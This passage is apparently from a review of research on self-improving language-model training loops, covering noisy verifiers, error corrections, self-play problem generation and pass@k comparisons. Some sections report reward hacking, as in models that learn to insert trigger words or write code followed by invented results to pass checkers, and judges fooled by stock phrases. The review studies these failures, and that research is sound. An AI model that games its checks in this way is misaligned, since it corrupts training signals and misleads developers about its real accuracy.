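To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They took the verdicts of a test suite as the truth and flipped them at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, the averages over five runs were as follows:

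| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. The collapse at −0.1 was surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, and that this lowered J further.

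The experiment is weaker evidence for "rate, not fate". Training ended while the scores were still far apart, and the researchers take no position on whether they would have converged. In their own theory, a penalty for moving away from the starting model stops errors from dying out completely, and noise then lowers final accuracy as well as the speed of learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that tolerance for noise also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points on MATH when rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

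In the two rows with a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs appears to do more harm than rejecting right ones. The paper connects this to another of its results, that errors eventually decline faster when the verifier never rejects a right answer, but that result favours the verifier that did worse.

The main equation explains the difference better. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the verifier that rejects correct programs and 0.68 for the one that accepts wrong programs, so learning should start more than twice as fast with the first. On a problem it solves 90% of the time, the order reverses. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard problems, and false negatives more on easy ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions against a general preference for either kind of error. In its tests, which used one random seed per setting,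 the best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped.

### Why the two results differ

The earlier filter accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model is wrong 80% of the time, then out of 100 answers, the filter accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Right answers then make up 18 of the 42 accepted answers, or 43%.

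With two possible labels, a learner that always picks the majority label is now always wrong. The classifier in *Beyond Model Collapse* behaves this way, and an error rate of 80% is above its threshold of 75%. Its next batch contains no right answers, so filtering again cannot help.

A learner that matches the filtered distribution is right 43% of the time, up from 20%. If it writes another batch, the filter again favours right answers by three to one:

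| | Odds of a right answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| After round 1 | 3 : 4 | 43% |
| After round 2 | 9 : 4 | 69% |
| After round 3 | 27 : 4 | 87% |

Each round multiplies the odds by $\phi/\psi$, so they rise whenever $\phi > \psi$, that is, when J is positive. The same condition applies to reinforcement learning, which takes smaller steps but also preserves the minority of right answers. The difference between the two results therefore concerns the learner, not the filter.

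Fine-tuning pushes a language model's probabilities towards the distribution of the training text, but greedy decoding then picks the most probable output at each step. Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding in both their transformer experiments. If a model is wrong most of the time, random sampling is safer for generating the next batch, because it preserves right answers that are not yet the most common.

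Committing to an answer is also less dangerous when the errors are scattered. If the 80% of answers that are wrong were split equally among four alternatives, 6 of the 20 instances of each would pass the filter, and the right answer, with 18, would be easily the most common.

### Errors the filter cannot see

Both theories treat all wrong answers alike, but real filters catch some kinds of error and miss others. Suppose 70% of a model's outputs are correct, and the filter accepts 90% of those. Another 20% contain errors that the filter can usually detect, and it accepts 10% of those. The remaining 10% contain errors that it cannot detect, so it accepts all of them. The filter therefore accepts 40% of all wrong outputs, and J starts at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

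If the model matches the filtered distribution after each round, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Correct | Detectable errors | Undetectable errors | J on these outputs | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 1 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 0.05 | 89% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.3% | 15% | −0.08 | 91% |
| 10 | 71% | 0% | 29% | −0.10 | 93% |
| 19 | 49% | 0% | 51% | −0.10 | 95% |

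Accuracy rises to about 85%, then falls below half by round 19. The filter never changes, but J does, because the model stops making the errors the filter can detect, leaving only those it always accepts. The acceptance rate improves steadily throughout, even after accuracy starts to fall.

The rule about the sign of J still holds at each step, since accuracy starts to fall in the round after J turns negative. But the starting value of J does not predict the outcome. For lasting improvement, the filter must accept right answers at a higher rate than any kind of wrong answer. If it accepted all the right answers in this example, the ratio of right answers to undetectable errors would stay at seven to one, and accuracy would level off at 87.5%. If it accepted only 80% of the undetectable errors, those errors would slowly disappear.

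In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced all three outcomes in the title by adding errors to a perfect checker for decimal sums. They compared random errors, which are independent of what the model writes, with systematic errors, which particular outputs trigger. Random errors mostly delayed learning. One systematic error, rejecting correct answers in a common format, had the same effect because the models learned to avoid that format.

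The checker did more damage when it accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true sum. The models learned to give such answers, and by about step 50 the checker accepted nearly everything. Training stalled because almost all rewards were then equal.

In other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", they learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

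The initial false-positive rate did not predict whether training would plateau or collapse. Total collapse could follow even a very low initial rate. In one comparison, a filter that accepted errors on only one side of the true sum caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so had a strictly higher error rate, caused only a plateau. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so.

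Wrong answer keys are another systematic error. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and rewards the matching mistake, so J on that problem is negative even if it is positive on average. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used a Qwen2.5-Math model's own mistakes as the answer key. Training on these answers gave accuracies 8–10% lower than training on correct ones, and no higher than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

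Their result also qualifies the earlier finding by Shao and colleagues that incorrect labels greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math models. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the labels marked as incorrect in that dataset were correct, and they removed those labels before training. Accuracy on new problems still did not collapse, although the equation for a single problem might suggest that it would. Learning an arbitrary wrong answer to one problem does not necessarily make a model wrong about others.

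Ordinary human mistakes do similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

### What real filters miss

Published error rates vary widely between types of filter. The first three rows below come from Gupta and Joshi. The last uses measurements from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, with the share of right answers rejected worked out from the others:

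| Filter | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Trained reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 judging a 7-billion-parameter model, hard MATH problems | about 15% | 5% | about 0.80 |

All four have a J well above zero, but these values come from fixed sets of outputs. During training, the model can start producing outputs that the filter judges poorly. Single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

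Rajput and colleagues measured how a filter's blind spot, the share of wrong answers it accepts, depends on the model it judges. They used GPT-4o-mini throughout to judge Qwen2.5 models' answers on GSM8K. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, with no clear change between 7 and 32 billion. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so if training has the same effect on a model's mistakes, a filter that worked at the start of a loop may become inadequate. However, these tests compared different models rather than following one model as it learned.

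On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, accepted only 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones. Rajput and colleagues studied cascades, in which a more expensive model replaces every rejected answer, so rejecting correct answers removes much of the saving. In a training loop, it mainly requires generating extra samples, which makes a strict judge more attractive there.

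They also ran a loop that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of its rejected GSM8K answers. In every round, the judge rated about 3% of the answers that users received as wrong, but checking against the reference answers showed that 14% to 32% were wrong. Their theory predicts that error levels off near the share of answers that were both wrong and accepted at the start, because the loop never trains on these. For the 7-billion-parameter model on hard MATH with GPT-4o-mini, that would be 0.39 × 0.42, or about 16%. They could not confirm the prediction, because fine-tuning made the student worse with every teacher they tried. The training runs used a single seed, but chance variation is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 3% and at least 14%.

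### Checking the steps as well as the answer

An answer checker cannot detect bad reasoning that ends in the right number. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) added three automatic checks to the usual comparison with the reference answer. One recalculates the arithmetic in each solution, another looks for quantities that change value without explanation, and the third rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people.

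The experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem in every round:

| Filter | Before training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Majority answer | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Reference answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Reference answer and step checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

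Step checking was slightly behind after one round and more than five points ahead after five rounds, so a comparison that stopped after the first would have favoured the filter that ended up behind. We would expect this pattern if flawed solutions accumulate slowly, as undetectable errors do in the worked example. The advantage carried over to MATH, where the final scores were 51.2% with step checks and 46.2% without.

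The step checks rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Xinyu Zhang calls these "lucky guesses", but the checks are too crude to show that they were guesses. They find sums and named quantities by matching patterns in the text, so a sound solution can fail if it uses the same word for two things. A solution can also pass with up to a fifth of its recognised sums wrong, or with no recognisable sums. The cookie solution that adds 4 and 2 would pass. The gain may come partly from favouring solutions that set out their working clearly.

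### A test suite with known gaps

The planted faults in decimal sums were extreme. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) tested how much harm ordinary gaps in a test suite do, using an analysis plan fixed before the data existed. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 Python tasks. One version rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task, while the other required them to pass about 100 newer tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and 400 training steps.

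The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained with the original tests, and the planned statistical test indicated that the difference was probably below 0.75 points. The result was similar in two other model families.

All 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones were inspected, and about 48% were judged wrong. The rest failed because of quirks in the newer tests. Wrong programs did not become more common during training, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

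This may be because a weak test suite accepts certain wrong programs every time and right programs nearly every time, so the ratio between them hardly changes. In the worked example, by contrast, undetectable errors grew because the filter accepted them more often than right answers. The models also showed no sign of learning to exploit gaps in the tests. Chuyifei Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, and a stronger model might find gaps that these models never reached.

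The study also found a way to locate the gaps in the tests with little computation. It sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

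### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a filter's error rates, it might seem possible to correct the rewards instead of the filter. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Write $\rho_0$ for the false-positive rate, $\rho_1$ for the false-negative rate and $\tilde R$ for the verifier's reward of 0 or 1. The backward correction replaces this reward with

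$$\hat R=\frac{\tilde R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

The denominator is J. For the filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection. A right answer then receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. But if J were 0.1, the correction would multiply the random variation in the rewards by ten.

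The forward correction avoids that division. It weights each accepted output by the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$, and each rejected one by $\rho_1-1$, which are 0.1 and −0.9 here. The weights average zero for right answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so on average they push the model in the correct direction. This method needs only $\rho_1$, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by asking a small language model to re-examine a random sample of rejected answers.

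Neither correction works if applied before GRPO's normalisation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1.17 and −0.5 into the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections afterwards. A related method, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), recovers the correct gradient exactly for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and approximately for GRPO itself.

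With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for Cai and colleagues' method and up to 6.7 for *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The corrections assume that a verifier has one error rate for all right answers and one for all wrong answers. In the example with undetectable errors, where the rates are initially $\rho_0=0.4$ and $\rho_1=0.1$, the backward correction gives right answers an average reward of 1.0 and undetectable errors 1.2, so training still favours the errors. When Zhu and Kang made half of the answer keys wrong, the forward correction and several other modified algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO.

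Errors like these require a better filter or occasional access to the truth. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to keep improvement from stalling permanently, though it was still delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every other step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word.

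## Where do fresh problems and facts come from?

Even a perfect filter can only choose among a model's attempts at the problems in the loop. Once the model solves all of those problems every time, its attempts all earn the same reward and it stops learning. The loop then needs new problems, which must come from the model or an outside source.

### Programs as puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model only on programming puzzles that it wrote itself. Each puzzle consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns. The loop hides one of these and asks the model to work it out. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, with input 3 and output 7:

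- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7, and looks for an input that produces 7. Any input that works counts as correct, because the checker simply runs the program on it.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program. The checker tests this on the hidden pairs too, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

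To start a round, the model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a different one. Python runs the new program twice. The puzzle is valid if the program raises no error, gives the same output both times and avoids a list of forbidden packages. The same model then attempts the puzzle several times. If $\bar r$ is the share of successful attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

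The solver receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, and one update trains the model in both roles. The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but report that the loop could have started without it.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, three of the comparable models scored higher, between 41.6 and 45.8.

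Python puzzles teach little of the mathematics in these tests, so the 15-point gain probably reflects better use of what the model learned in pre-training. Llama-3.1-8B, which began with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen model.

The Python interpreter provides an outside signal, because running a program can correct the model's mistakes about what the program does. But all of its output follows from the rules of the language. Those rules are a small source of information, like the rules of chess in AlphaZero, and computation can produce an unlimited number of exercises from them.

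Variety seems to have mattered more than carefully tuned difficulty. With the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8 overall. The score fell to 45.4 without any training of the proposer, and to 43.8 without earlier puzzles in the proposer's prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make puzzles harder by requiring new programs to build on old ones. Given an earlier program $g$, the proposer was supposed to write an $f$ that did something further with $g(x)$. It often wrote an $f$ that returned $g(x)$ unchanged, which made the puzzle no harder, and the researchers dropped the idea. Liu, Qi and colleagues cite *Absolute Zero* as evidence that proposers drift towards trivial problems, but *Absolute Zero* reports this only for that experiment. In another test, starting the loop with programs from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, raised programming scores early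 on, but the scores then plateaued at about the same level as without those programs.

### Mathematics without an answer key

A code interpreter cannot check answers to mathematics questions written in ordinary words, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes as the answers. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. Wang and colleagues later ran this loop for 15 rounds.

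The proposer writes a question, and the solver answers it 10 times. The most common answer becomes the label. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

A question gets a reward of 1 if 5 of the 10 answers match the label, 0.4 if 8 match, and 0 if all 10 match. The loop also penalizes repetition, so if a quarter of a batch is near-copies, each near-copy loses 0.25. After five updates, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the loop keeps those with 3 to 7 matching answers. The solver then trains on these for 15 steps, with the majority answers as the key.

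Three rounds of the loop raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45.0. Training on human-labelled problems raised it to 50.6, less than a point above the loop's result. For this model and these tests, the human answers may also have helped mainly by helping the model use what it already knew.

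In the fourth round, the average fell by more than two points. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after the first round and then declined. Larger models improved for longer, but models of every size eventually got worse.

The questions had become harder, as intended. A solver saved after the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. The labels also became less accurate. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini gave 71%, 56% and 49%, so the decline is more certain than the exact accuracy in any round.

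Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were right, but the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduced the models' variety or amplified their biases.

When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, its score peaked after one round, and by the third round only 33% of its labels were right. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its answer key comes from Python, so the solver's overconfidence cannot affect it.

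### How hard should a problem be?

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds with probability $p$ each time. Group-normalised reinforcement learning needs at least one success and one failure, and the chance of getting both is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight independent attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, 57% if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 8% if it succeeds 1% of the time. The variance of the verdicts, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, is also greatest when $p$ is one half.

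Huang, Yu and colleagues justify their reward by showing that the solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours randomness. This is only a minimum, so it does not prove that the distance is greatest when $p$ is one half. A solver may have most to learn from a problem it always fails, but it cannot learn the solution if every attempt gets the same rejection.

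Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, compared several proposer rewards in a loop that writes questions from documents. Their own reward is a bell-shaped function of the variance. For eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Attempts counted as right | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
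| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

With the same documents and the same 4-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero's reward, which favors the hardest problems the solver can solve at all, led to an average score of 40.7. The rewards from R-Zero and SPICE, which favor problems the solver gets right half the time, worked better, with average scores of 43.6 and 44.9.

This also requires an answer key that does not depend on the solver. When Python supplies the answer, a success rate of one half means that the puzzle is difficult but has a known solution. R-Zero instead takes the label from a majority vote of the solver's answers, so the same rate means that half of those answers contradict the label. It therefore gives its highest reward to questions with doubtful labels, and an ambiguous question can receive as much reward as a hard one. Discarding questions with fewer than three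 matching answers removes only the worst cases.

### Does the loop keep producing something to learn?

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play stalls when more data stops adding learnable structure. They tested this with Absolute Zero's three kinds of puzzle, using epiplexity to estimate how much reusable structure a solver could extract.

Stronger proposers wrote puzzles with more structure, and induction puzzles had much more than the other two kinds. As solver size increased, solvers extracted more structure up to a point and then less, which the researchers attribute to memorisation. When they ran the self-play loop for several iterations, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer began repeating the same patterns.

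The experiments were small, and the researchers acknowledge that few others have tested their measure. They also require learnable information to increase in every round, which is stricter than necessary. A loop that supplied the same amount of new structure each round would still give the model something to learn, so the solver's decline is better evidence of failure than the fluctuation.

One proposal is to preserve the asymmetry between the roles, so that setting and checking a problem stay easier than solving it. This lasts only if the solver's improvements carry over to the proposer and the verifier. For instance, the model could take a good solution and write the question it answers. A second proposal is to increase the model's capacity as the data become richer, by adding parameters or allowing longer reasoning. A third is to search actively for outside information, using the solver's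 failures to decide what to look up and then writing tasks that require the retrieved material.

Their experiments support the diagnosis but do not test these remedies. The R-Zero results suggest that capacity alone is not enough, since larger models also declined. Preserving asymmetry and adding capacity can help a model extract more from what is already in the loop, but only outside information can raise the limit set by the data processing inequality.

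### Questions from a hidden document

SPICE brings in outside material from 20,000 web documents. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of the documents, writes a question, and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question. The answer key is therefore based on what the document's author wrote, although the proposer can still misread it.

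One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later, it generated a question about how far a fictional planet is from its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The solver had to compare angular sizes, and the answer still matched a distance in the passage.

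Liu, Jin and colleagues report average gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning. These are percentage points averaged over four base models, and the individual test scores bear them out to within about 0.1 points. The gains vary between models. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four, improved by 5.7 points in mathematics and 5.5 in general reasoning. Average scores over all 11 tests were as follows:

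| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

Some of the improvement over the base models probably comes from learning how to present an answer. OctoThinker-3B scored 3.5% before training and 26.8% after on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%. Qwen3-4B improved from 72.6% to 92.7% on GSM8K, but the same untrained model scored 87.8% in the R-Zero paper. Comparing SPICE with other loops is fairer, because all the trained models had the chance to learn the format. SPICE beat the better of R-Zero and Absolute Zero by 2.2 to 4.2 points.

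The ablation (a test with one component removed) gives a similar estimate. Qwen3-4B rose from 35.8 to 40.7 without documents and to 43.9 with them. Self-play alone accounted for 4.9 points of the 8.1-point gain, and the documents added the other 3.2.

The choice of documents also affected what the model got better at:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
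| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Mathematical documents raised the mathematics average by 13 points and the other average by only 2. This is good evidence that the source matters, since the model, the reward and the way of checking answers stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the documents supplied new knowledge, because much of the web text may already have been in the models' pre-training data. In that case, a passage would direct the proposer to a topic without adding new information.

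### Environments, hints and a memory of past tasks

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from single questions to environments in which a model acts over several turns. The proposer writes a Python program that presents a situation, responds to each action and checks whether the solver has succeeded. Some environments are games, such as guessing a hidden word from feedback on earlier guesses. Others simulate software tools and a database.

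For each environment, the proposer also writes a hint that gives a key idea without revealing the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference in average reward estimates how much there is to learn. In one game about locating a fault in a fibre, the average reward was 0 without the hint and 1 with it. A gap like this shows that the task is difficult but possible, whereas a success rate of zero alone could also mean the program is broken. If the solver does equally well both ways, it has probably mastered the task. The proposer's full reward combines this difference with a larger bonus for environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

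The proposer also receives a fresh sample from a collection of 15,000 documents and a memory of earlier environments, each marked with how much the hint helped. The variety of the environments came from the documents. The researchers measured it with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. Divided by the number of environments, the score was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without them. It was 0.70 with documents but without the memory or any training of the proposer.

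The memory and the proposer's training helped keep the environments at a useful difficulty. In the full system, the share of environments that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third late in training. Most environments were still too easy or too hard, but the system kept producing useful ones throughout the 400 steps.

SPADE raised the average score of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters from 50.2 to 58.3 across eight reasoning and programming tests not used in training. Training on a fixed set of environments written in advance by the same model raised the score to 51.4, and a fixed set designed by people raised it to 53.0. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, SPADE's lead over the human-designed set was less than 2 points. The largest model gained 6 to 18 points on four kinds of procedural puzzle but only about 1 point on competition mathematics,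 so the benefit was greatest on tasks that resembled the training games.

### Loops that search

SPICE's solver has to answer from memory, but other loops let the solver look things up. *Search Self-play*, a 2025 paper, trains one model both to write and to answer questions that require a search engine. The proposer searches for material and writes a question and answer from what it finds. Before using the question, the loop gives the model the proposer's documents and tests whether it can reach the stated answer. If it can't, the question or the answer is probably faulty. Questions that pass go to the solver, which has to find the evidence itself.

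Like SPADE's hints, this test uses extra information to show that a problem can be solved. It does not show that the documents are correct. If a web page gives the wrong date, the proposer and the solver can agree on that date and both pass.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar loop and reports that its agents match or exceed strong search agents trained with human-written questions. It attributes the weakness of earlier data-free loops on open-domain questions to a lack of varied data and tools. A search agent can also improve by learning how to search, without memorising the facts it finds. Those facts stay in the documents, where someone can update them without retraining the model.

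### Inputs without answers

New inputs can be useful even if nobody supplies the answers. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, new articles alone changed what the next model learned.

This can happen in the number game, where the model's data still don't settle whether the secret rule accepts even numbers or multiples of 3. Suppose the model now receives a list of the numbers that people will ask about, 12, 18 and 30, without any verdicts. Both rules accept all three. If whoever made the list chose the numbers without regard to the rule, the list gives no evidence about which rule is right, but it shows that the model can answer every question anyway. If the list were 8, 10 and 14, the rules would disagree on every number, and the model would need the missing bit to answer.

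Inputs can also contain the material for an answer, as a news article contains the facts that belong in its summary. Even a bare mathematics problem carries some information if a person wrote it for an exam, because the author probably made sure it had a definite answer. The majority-vote loops that use human-written problems benefit from this, whereas R-Zero's proposer can earn a reward for a question with no good answer.

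### From the document to the weights

A loop can have access to new facts and still fail to absorb them. SE-Bench (February 2026) tests for this by renaming the functions in NumPy, a widely used Python library, so that a model cannot know the names from pre-training. The tasks are simple for a model that has the documentation, but the test withholds it, so the model has to remember the new names.

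Models could learn the library from exercises they had written themselves when they trained by imitation, but not when they trained by reinforcement learning. The exercises therefore contained enough to learn from, and much of the failure was due to the update method. One likely reason is that imitation gives the model the right function name directly, while under reinforcement learning a model that almost never writes that name gets almost only rejections, which carry very little information.

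SPICE trains its solver by reinforcement learning, so the same difficulty should apply to the facts in its documents. A solver that never produces 3,475 km as the Moon's diameter cannot learn it from rejected answers. A multiple-choice question makes the fact easier to learn by listing the right figure among four options, but the verdicts then provide at most the 2 bits needed to pick one. To teach a model many new facts, a developer would probably do better to train it directly on the documents, or on answers the model writes itself that state the facts.

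## Does the loop teach new abilities or make rare successes common?

A model that never gives the Moon's correct diameter cannot learn it by having its wrong answers rejected. If the same is true of methods for solving problems, a loop that filters or rewards a model's own attempts can only make the model use its existing methods more often. An ordinary test score counts one attempt per problem, so it rises whether the model learns new methods or uses existing ones more often. To distinguish these cases, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training and compare the results.

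### How a base model can overtake its trained version

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%. The chance that it fails a given problem 64 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or 4%, so its pass@64 is 96%. After training, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, but its pass@64 has fallen to 60%.

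| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 32 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The curves cross at 18 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs an answer at the first attempt, although it can no longer solve four problems in ten.

A crossing shows that the model stopped solving some problems after training, but it may also have learned to solve new ones. A model that learned two new problems and lost ten would still fall behind at 64 attempts. To find the two new ones, we have to compare the results problem by problem.

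### Crossings in mathematics and programming

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) to versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models led at the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

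The problem-by-problem results support the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

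| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

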